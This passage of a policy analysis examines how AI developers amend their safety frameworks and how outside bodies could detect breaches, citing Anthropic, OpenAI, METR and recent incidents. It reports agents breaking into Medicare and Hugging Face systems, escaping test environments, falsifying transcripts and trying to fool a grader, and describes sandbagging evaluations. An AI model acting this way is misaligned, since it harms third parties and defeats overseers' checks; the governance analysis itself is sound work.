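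| Treasury-backed plan | AI and financial companies would help set standards | Not reported | An independent body reporting to the SEC | Unclear; 杨 mentions industry funding | Not reported | Not reported |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The Authority | Not reported | Undecided; certified auditors would have a part | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| White House Accord | The signatory companies | Not stated | An external auditor assesses controls; a board committee oversees fixes | Not stated; companies agreed in December to hire the auditor | Committee: internal and external reports. Auditor: not stated | None |
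| Paris call | Signatories, who agreed to develop common technical standards | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Some independent testing of models; other access not reported | Not reported |
| Dumfries House Principles | Companies helped with the drafting | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | No reporting duty | None |

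## Who may amend the charter, and what stops a convenient amendment

An enforcer compares what a developer did with the rules in force at the time. Suppose a developer's finished model scores above the charter's threshold for biological weapons, and the developer releases it on Monday without the extra safety tests. An enforcer that sees the score can prove a breach. But if the developer raises the threshold above that score on the Friday before, an enforcer with the same evidence has to find that the developer complied, even though the model is just as dangerous.

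Two changes to Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), are milder examples. Anthropic's public log of changes (2026) records that on 14 May 2025 the company narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves Anthropic had to guard against. The revised standard excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under this standard.

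Anthropic explained that the danger came mostly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a trick that gets round a model's safeguards) was more likely than a theft to cause this. That may well be right, and the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed the older standard. But an outside body enforcing the charter on release day could have applied only the narrower standard.

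The earlier change came in October 2024, when Anthropic extended the maximum interval between evaluations from three months to six and disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. It argued that the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality tests. The new rule allowed a five-month gap between evaluations, which would have clearly breached the old one.

### Five grades of amendment power

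Charters differ in how much a developer has to do before it can change a rule. There are roughly five grades:

- **At will.** The developer changes the text when it likes and owes nobody an explanation.
- **With published reasons.** The developer can still change anything, but it has to publish the new text and justify it.
- **With notice and delay.** The new text takes effect some time after publication, so that staff, rivals and officials can object first.
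- **With an outsider's consent.** Somebody other than the developers has to agree. This is an amendment lock.
- **Not at all for a fixed term.** Nobody can change the rule before a set date.

In the earlier calculation, A stood for the cost of amending a rule instead of breaking it. Requiring the developer to publish its reasons raises A by the embarrassment this causes, which may be small. The effect of a notice period is easier to calculate. Suppose releasing 60 days early earns the developer $500 million, spread evenly at about $8.3 million a day, and an amendment costs $20 million in negotiation and bad press. With no notice period, the developer nets $480 million by amending. With 30 days' notice, it gains only 30 days, worth $250 million, so it nets $230 million and still amends. With 60 days' notice, it gains no time and loses $20 million by amending.

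A notice period removes the gain from amending a rule if it lasts at least as long as the delay the rule imposes. But a developer may not wait for the test result before announcing the amendment. Training a leading model takes months, and staff can see its abilities rising along the way, so the developer can give notice early and let the period run out during training. Notice works well against hurried amendments, but only someone with the power to refuse an amendment can stop one planned this way.

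### What developers have changed

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The 2025 version still required Anthropic to pause training in some circumstances. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 and dropped that requirement.

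Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says Anthropic cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two scenarios, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that could achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

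In one scenario, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it must delay until it has contained the risk as well as they have.

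The developer in the opening example is in neither position. It has no lead, because its rival is about to release a comparable model, so it would have to delay only if it had strong evidence that all its competitors were careful. The new text therefore imposes no duty to wait in a close race against a careless rival, where the pressure to skip tests is greatest.

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others with weak protections carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument is serious, but Anthropic gave up the duty before any rival had forced it to.

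The old pledge also had an exception. A footnote in the 2025 version let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. In *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Ayobami (2025) objected to an earlier version of this footnote, arguing that competing labs should never have discretion to abandon vital safeguards and that government regulation should settle the matter. Still, an enforcer could have checked whether a rival had crossed a threshold without protections. Version 3.0 doesn't require any such event before Anthropic carries on.

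In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. An enforcer applying the policy's text would probably have found no breach, because the policy had always let Anthropic's board change it. Under both versions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose a change and the board approves it. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic created, but doesn't need its agreement.

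Anthropic weakened its notice rule. It used to promise to publish a new version before it took effect, but may now publish it on the same day. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February, the day it came into force, so outsiders had almost no time to object. Anthropic had issued four more versions by 8 July, compared with only three amendments in the 29 months before version 3.0.

OpenAI changed its own framework in April 2025. It had previously said that it would not release any model presenting more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* now includes a clause for the case where another developer releases a model of high or critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements on three conditions:

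- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

This clause gives OpenAI a small power to amend the charter in response to a rival's conduct. The conditions are useful because an outsider could easily see whether OpenAI had made the acknowledgement and could test some of the information it shared. But OpenAI decides whether the rival's release qualifies, and its leadership has the final say on safeguards. If two competing companies had such clauses, each could cite the other's conduct, although the third condition should stop them from taking turns lowering their safeguards.

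The table sets the earlier wording from Anthropic and Fortune beside the later wording from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pausing | If a model in training matches one that needs stronger security, "we will pause training until" the security is in place | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only in the two scenarios about competitors |
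| Anthropic: notice of changes | Publication "before any changes take effect" | Publication "prior to or on its effective date" |
| Anthropic: approval of changes | Board, consulting the Trust | Board, consulting the Trust |
| OpenAI: risky releases | No release above "medium risk" | Release possible with safeguards; OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" after a rival's release |

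OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, the highest in its scheme. On 7 August 2026 it decided that Astra, a model it was developing, might have critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was already under way. If Astra is at the Critical level, the update came later than OpenAI had expected, and OpenAI was revising the rules while it held a model they would cover.

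However, OpenAI had already tightened its practices. It paused one kind of training on its latest deployment models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It isolated risky computing jobs more strictly and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covered. A sensible charter would have let OpenAI take all these steps without waiting for a vote.

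The overlap leaves an enforcer unsure which version of the charter applies to Astra. A charter could settle this in advance by stating that the version in force when a model crosses a threshold still applies to that model, except where a later version is stricter. The Friday amendment in the opening example would then have no effect on Monday's release.

### The Trust and California's rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its July 2026 version, gives the company's Trust only a consultative role in amendments. The Trust seems a natural body to hold a veto over them, since in April 2026 Anthropic gave it the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But it cannot block a change to the rules that those reviewers consider when reading the reports. It does have indirect influence, because Anthropic designed it to elect, in time, a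 majority of the company's directors.

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it expected most changes to the Trust to need the agreement of the trustees and of either the board or the stockholders. But it included a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the Trust's powers grow. The announcement described the Trust as an experiment, and it is reasonable to have a way to change it if the experiment fails. But if the Trust were given a veto over RSP changes, enough stockholders acting together could remove that veto.

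California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds a limited check. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties for violations. A developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This is a weak form of the second grade of amendment power, because the developer can publish after making the change. It could release a model under the modified framework before publishing its justification. No official has to approve the modification or find the justification convincing, although the law's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk might cover a dishonest one.

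The rule may also not cover the document that outsiders care about. In a footnote to version 3.0, Anthropic says that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and that separate compliance frameworks address laws, such as SB 53, that set specific thresholds. A company with an ambitious public policy and a narrower legal one could therefore weaken the public policy without modifying the legal one.

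### How four existing locks work

American securities law has the most developed system for reviewing rule changes made by an industry body. FINRA can write a new rule for brokers but must file it with the SEC. Thomas describes two tracks. A wholesale revision goes out for public comment and needs SEC approval, which often takes a few months. A minor or uncontroversial change takes effect on publication, after which the public has 60 days to comment and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it.

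On the slower track, the statute gives the SEC 45 days from publication, which it can extend to 90, to approve the rule, reject it or open formal proceedings. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 240 days of publication. An industry body therefore knows roughly how long it will wait, and the SEC can't block a proposal by ignoring it.

Thomas would give an AI body the same two tracks, with updates to testing benchmarks and evaluation protocols on the fast one. I think this is the riskiest part of his proposal, because replacing a benchmark is how a developer would get a troublesome model through. The developer in the opening example has to wait two months. If the industry body eased its biological test with immediate effect, the developer could release the model the next day. The agency could still reverse the change on day 59, but that wouldn't undo the release. Reversal would achieve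 almost nothing for a model whose weights anyone can download. Benchmark changes could stay on the fast track if they applied only to models that had not yet taken the old test.

ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names, gives several groups the power to approve or block changes to its bylaws. The board can amend an ordinary bylaw unless the Empowered Community, an association of five groups, rejects the change. The five represent internet address registries, country-code domains, generic domains such as .com, individual users and governments. The Fundamental Bylaws, which cover ICANN's mission, its independent review process and the Community's own powers, are harder to change. Amending one requires a vote in favour by three-quarters of the directors, then support from at least three of the five groups, with no more than one objecting. This amendment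 rule is itself a Fundamental Bylaw, so the board cannot remove it by an easier vote.

The Community first used this approval power in 2017, when it agreed to move responsibility for handling certain complaints from one board committee to another. The case shows that a strict approval rule can still allow an uncontroversial change, but not how well the rule would hold up if the board badly wanted a change that outsiders opposed. The domain-name companies also take part in the group for generic domains, so some of ICANN's outsiders are businesses that it regulates. An AI charter modeled on this arrangement would need to prevent developers from controlling enough groups to carry a vote.

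After a public inquiry into press misconduct, the British government obtained a Royal Charter in 2013 that created the Press Recognition Panel, which decides whether a press self-regulator is independent and effective enough to be officially recognised. Nobody can change the charter until two-thirds of those voting in each House of Parliament have approved a draft of the change. An ordinary statute passed the same year stops ministers from recommending an amendment to the monarch until that condition is met.

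A later Parliament could get around the lock in two ways. It could repeal the statute by a simple majority, or it could leave the charter alone and remove the reasons for obeying it, which is more or less what happened. Most national newspapers joined a regulator that never applied for recognition. A separate law would have exposed publishers outside a recognised regulator to their opponents' legal costs, but ministers never brought it into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024 by an ordinary vote. An AI charter could be weakened in the same way if its drafters locked the safety thresholds but left membership or penalties easy to change.

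Meta created the Oversight Board to review the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Amending the board's charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the board's members and a majority of the trustees who run the board's finances, so neither Meta nor the board can change the board's charter powers on its own.

This arrangement protects the Oversight Board's charter but leaves Meta free to change the content rules that the board applies. In January 2025 Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. The board later complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, but the charter gave it no power to veto them. An AI enforcer would be in the same position if developers kept control of the tests and thresholds, even if its budget and judges were secure and nobody could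 amend its charter.

Limits on amending a charter can also fail if the developer decides what the text means. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive resolved unintended ambiguities, and the company aimed to clarify them in the next update. A developer with that power can get much of the effect of an amendment without changing the text. If outsiders have to consent to amendments, they also need the final say on what the existing rules mean.

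### Quick to tighten, slow to loosen

Restrictions on amendment can preserve mistakes. The US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress prohibit the slave trade, which protected one of the document's worst provisions for twenty years. AI charters are likely to contain many ordinary mistakes, because their drafters are writing tests for systems that don't exist yet.

Anthropic's experience gives some support to this objection. Under its first policy, the board approved evaluations in advance. The company found that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical, and that predefined tests could miss new risks or exaggerate known ones. By 2026 it considered a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and preferred to set out what a developer should be able to argue about a model's safety. These reports deserve some skepticism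 because they come from a developer describing rules that constrained it, but the point about tests becoming outdated is hard to dispute.

Making a charter hard to amend may also weaken it before anyone signs it. A developer that needs an outsider's consent to relax a promise has reason to promise less or use vaguer words, whereas it might make a demanding promise if it knew it could revise that promise the next year. The outsider could also refuse a sensible amendment to win an unrelated concession.

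One option is asymmetric amendment, which lets developers tighten a rule at once but loosen it only after notice and with an outsider's consent. OpenAI's stricter controls for Astra would have taken effect immediately, but Anthropic would have needed approval to remove the pause. Anthropic already applies a weaker version to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals. It says it will "strive to avoid" making the goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. However, the goals are not hard commitments, and Anthropic judges its own reasons for revising them.

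The scheme needs a definition of loosening. An amendment is a pure loosening if it allows some actions that the old charter forbade and forbids nothing new. It is a pure tightening if it forbids everything that the old charter did and more. Many real amendments are neither, because they allow some actions that the old charter forbade and forbid others that it allowed. In these definitions, failing to do something that a charter requires counts as a forbidden action.

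The amendment that Anthropic adopted on 8 July 2026 is a good test, since it made five changes at once:

1. Anthropic now has to disclose, at a high level, that it has redacted something from a public risk report. This is a tightening, though a cheap one, because its previous report already met the standard.
2. At least 200 employees have to receive the full, unredacted report. Previously all staff with regular clearance received it, and they now get a minimally redacted one.
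3. A report can describe the company's models and activities as they stood up to 30 days before publication, so it may leave out the newest ones.
4. Several outside reviewers can each examine a different part of the report, provided that at least one of them sees each part.
5. Anthropic does not count a model as crossing the threshold for automated AI research if overall AI progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools.

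In a single vote on the whole package, support for the new disclosure duty could also pass the other four changes. The charter should therefore require developers to split a package wherever its parts can stand alone. The disclosure duty could then take effect on 8 July while the other changes wait for approval.

Some changes have good and bad effects that splitting can't separate. Sharing the full report with fewer employees weakens a check on management, because fewer people can notice that the public version omits something important. It also reduces the chance that a secret leaks, which was Anthropic's reason for the change. By the definition above, the change is still a pure loosening, because Anthropic may now withhold something it previously had to share, and the new rule doesn't forbid anything the old one allowed. It should go on the slow track, and the outsider should be able to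 grant a short exemption if a particular secret needs protection sooner.

The research threshold matters most because it determines which models count as "highly capable", and therefore when Anthropic must seek outside review of a heavily redacted report and when its remaining duties to delay can apply. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement in AI, which it has found difficult to define. Readers who took the old wording to cover AI's contribution to progress would call the change a loosening, while those who took it to cover the total rate of progress would call it a clarification.

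The same question came up in April, when Anthropic described another edit to this threshold as a clarification. The earlier phrase could have meant either that AI doubled the overall rate of progress or that it doubled researchers' productivity, and Anthropic chose the first meaning. Progress also depends on computing power, so productivity could plausibly double well before overall progress did. The threshold is therefore probably harder to trigger under the chosen meaning. Anthropic may have intended that meaning all along, but a developer that labels its own amendments can, in good faith, use the fast track for a change that loosens the charter. The outside body has to decide how each amendment is labeled, and a disputed change should wait.

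Quick tightening also has drawbacks. If OpenAI had written its two-week training pause into a charter of this kind, it would have needed an outsider's consent to resume. Developers will take fewer precautions if they expect each one to be hard to undo, so emergency rules should expire on a date set when they are adopted.

When several developers share a charter, a majority could use a stricter rule to harm a competitor. It could use the fast track to require a test that only its members have built, which would immediately put a smaller rival in breach. To prevent this, the fast track could bind only the developers that voted for the new rule, and the outside body could decide after a hearing whether to extend it to the rest.

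## How an outside body finds out about a breach

An enforcer that knows which version of the charter applies still has to find out what the developer did. When a model scores above the biological-weapons threshold, the enforcer needs to know which tests the developer ran, what the model scored, who decided to release it and what happened afterwards. The developer normally holds all of this information, because its engineers run the tests, its managers decide on the release in meetings and internal messages, and its own systems store the results and monitor the released model. An outsider can test the released model to learn what it can do, but those tests don't show what the developer knew on release day.

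In the earlier calculation, p was the chance that the enforcer learns of a breach. Where the enforcer depends on the developer's reports, p is a product of several chances. Suppose a developer notices 80% of its own breaches and reports half of those, and the enforcer recognises 90% of the reported breaches as breaches. Then p = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. If a law made the developer report every breach it noticed, p would double to 0.72. Raising it further would require the developer to notice more breaches or the enforcer to recognise more of those reported.

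### What developers report about themselves

A developer's self-report contains whatever its staff and monitoring have found and its management is willing to disclose. Self-reporting takes the fewest resources of any channel, and the people writing the report know the most. Anthropic, for example, admitted in a self-report that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late. But the outside body may learn of a breach late or never if the developer doesn't look for problems, decides that an event doesn't count, or waits until it understands the event better.

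OpenAI waited at least four weeks after recording a breach in Australia before it told the government. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, one of its internal agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI says it found no evidence that patient records were reached. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing old training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours, and the Prime Minister's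 office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to tell the agency. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and said the company had learned to "inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

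The Australian government is considering mandatory reports of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. Developers would no longer choose whether to report, but the effect would depend on which incidents count and when the deadline starts to run. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", a term that may be too narrow to cover the Medicare breach. The same deadline would have required OpenAI to report the breach by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did, but would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. A deadline that starts at discovery can also discourage developers from looking for breaches, so a charter should also require regular searches of the logs.

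An outside body could hardly do that searching itself. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data with its models. An outside body can instead check how well the company's search works, for example by planting known incidents in the logs and counting how many the company finds.

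### Documents and interviews

In a document audit, outsiders read the developer's risk reports, test results and internal records, and judge whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions. For example, in May 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

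METR could see the flaw because the argument was written out in the report. But the report also relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, such as its internal research tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that Anthropic had shared some of this evidence, but that METR did not review whether leaving it out of the report was appropriate. The easiest way for a developer to undermine an audit of its documents is to withhold unfavorable evidence. If the developer in the opening example ran the biological test twice and handed over only the lower score, an auditor could check every line of the report and find nothing wrong.

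Interviews can fill some of these gaps because employees remember the second test, or the meeting where somebody objected. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. A developer can limit what interviews reveal by choosing who speaks or having a manager sit in. It can also tell staff to volunteer nothing, as the American drug company executive described to Braithwaite. An interviewer who doesn't know about a second test may never ask about it.

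### What METR and Redwood could check after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test, the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI (2026) announced this the next day. The company had confirmed its part almost by accident, when it asked for the credentials involved to be revoked and learned that they already had been (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

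The victim was therefore the first source of information in this case, whereas the victim in Australia had noticed nothing. OpenAI had also missed several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an investigation by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe unusually deep access in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked at OpenAI for six days, analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, by reading them or using software, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They took no payment for the assessment.

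The investigation was originally planned for two days. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They knew enough to recognise that this set was incomplete, and they flagged the gaps. OpenAI chose to invite them back, and on the third visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some the investigators already had. With a less experienced team or a less willing company, the investigation might have ended after two days and produced a much thinner account.

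Several limits remained:

- The investigators could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly.
- OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators saw no sign otherwise, but had no independent copy to compare them with.
- The agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts. The investigators could not rule out subtler tampering that they had missed.
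- There was too much material to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse it. These ran on an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the incident, and the investigators were not confident that they would have caught it lying.

For an enforcer, the agreed scope is a bigger limit than any of these. Wijk and colleagues answered seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its planned fixes. Nearly all the data was from 7 July or later, so the investigators could say little about the warning signs that OpenAI had missed in the preceding weeks. Even complete answers to all seven questions would not have established whether OpenAI had kept its safety commitments.

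METR had published a more ambitious plan the day before the agreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outsiders to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepted that such an investigation could take weeks or months. An enforcer could reasonably start with a quick inquiry like the one in July, provided it can extend the scope without asking the developer.

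OpenAI could also redact any non-public information apart from the basic terms of the engagement, and it removed some context about how the main model was trained. Wijk and colleagues said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, when drafting and redacting, they took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this, because they wouldn't need an invitation.

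### Tests the enforcer runs itself

An enforcer that tests a model directly doesn't have to trust the developer's reported scores. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Outsiders can also test a company's defences. METR's list of publications describes two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers attacked the systems that monitor the companies' internal agents. Both found new vulnerabilities. Such vulnerabilities also affect self-reports, because a company can't report what its monitoring misses.

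A developer can weaken outside testing by providing the model late, allowing only a few days, or leaving on filters that block dangerous questions. If it knows the questions, it can also train the model to fail some of them. Suppose a biological test uses 100 tasks to represent thousands of others, and the charter's threshold is 50 correct answers. A model that can solve about 60% of all such tasks should score about 60. If the developer trained it to fail 15 test tasks that it can solve, it would score about 45 and pass as safe, but it would still solve about 60% of the tasks that aren't on the test.

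METR (2024) warned that a model could be altered to fail particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. Under its proposed protocol, evaluators try to draw out that ability with different prompts and tools, which makes it harder to game the evaluation this way.

Shared tests can lose their value even when the developer is honest. Test questions can end up in training data by accident, and a safety team under time pressure will tend to fix what it knows the test covers. The models may also use what they know about a test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in the July incident had read the public paper on the benchmark they were taking. The agents came to believe wrongly that a grader would check their transcripts for cheating, and put considerable effort into finding ways to fool it.

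Tests are difficult to keep secret when the model runs on the developer's computers, because the evaluator's questions pass through those computers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy as much as model owners do, and that current methods protect evaluators' privacy poorly. An enforcer could publish the subject of a test, the threshold and some retired questions, and keep the live questions to itself. The developer could not then check the live questions for mistakes, which is a real problem if a faulty test delays a release. A second evaluator could check them in advance, and during an appeal the enforcer could disclose the disputed questions and then replace them.

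### Levels of access and assurance

Outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. The paper proposes three levels of access to make it more exact. The last two columns below apply these levels to the developer with the biological test result.

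| Access level | What the evaluator gets | What it could detect | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access (questions in, answers out) and minimal information | A dangerous ability that appears under ordinary questioning | An ability hidden by filters or by training; whether the developer ran its own test |
| AL2 | Grey-box access (some of the model's inner workings) and substantial information | An ability that appears once safeguards are off; a reported score that the evaluator can't reproduce | Test runs the developer left out |
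| AL3 | White-box access (full inner workings) and comprehensive information | Signs that training suppressed an ability, or that the model is holding back | Who approved the release and why, unless the information includes records of decisions |

Charnock and colleagues designed these levels for measuring dangerous capabilities, so even the highest is not enough to monitor compliance with a charter. A breach also involves a decision by people, and access to the model's weights does not reveal records of that decision, such as a manager's emails.

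*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers companies' practices as well as their models. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be that a company's claims are true. They range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. An auditor at the lower levels relies more on what the company supplies, and could catch an honest mistake, a weak argument or a missing procedure, but would probably miss a concealed second test. Continuous checking is more likely to catch that test, because the auditor sees the results as they arrive. Even at the top level, an auditor would have trouble detecting a decision that two executives made in conversation and never wrote down.

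An outside body can have deep access to a developer's data without strong assurance that nothing is missing. In July, Wijk and colleagues saw raw reasoning that few outsiders ever see, but OpenAI had assembled the datasets and vouched for their completeness.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by promising to do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 5 October Reuters reported that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, though Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI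 said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve the full text of reports.

In mid-October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports.

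METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three planned tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the middle tier get less access but similar freedom to publish. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. If a lowest-tier evaluator found a breach by Anthropic, outsiders might learn of it only if Anthropic let the evaluator publish.

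OpenAI's pilot followed on 16 November. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four participating organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR is examining alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developer. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.

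Critics think this is less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the pilot and the choice of partners but says it does not meet the pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Access to internal messages matters a great deal to an enforcer, because a decision to ignore a test result is more likely to appear there than in a model's weights.

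Wide access can also produce more material than a small team can read. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Another difference is that bank examiners report to an authority that can act on their findings, while METR publishes its findings and has no enforcer to send them to.

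The arrangements are still much better than those for METR's early work. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said nobody should describe its tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. A charter could go further than the 2026 pledges by requiring embedded evaluators to report any suspected breach to the enforcer, without redactions and before publication.

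### Whistleblowers

An employee may know things that no evaluator has asked about, such as the existence of a second test or the name of the manager who told the team to drop it. A tip alone rarely proves a breach, but the enforcer can use it to decide which records to request and whom to interview. Tips are also the most likely way to learn about something senior management wants to hide.

Developers can limit what an outside body learns from employees by punishing those who speak, binding them to secrecy, or reducing the number who have the information. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who work on serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger, but it might not cover a researcher on another team. Anthropic's July amendment reduced the number of employees who must receive its full risk report.

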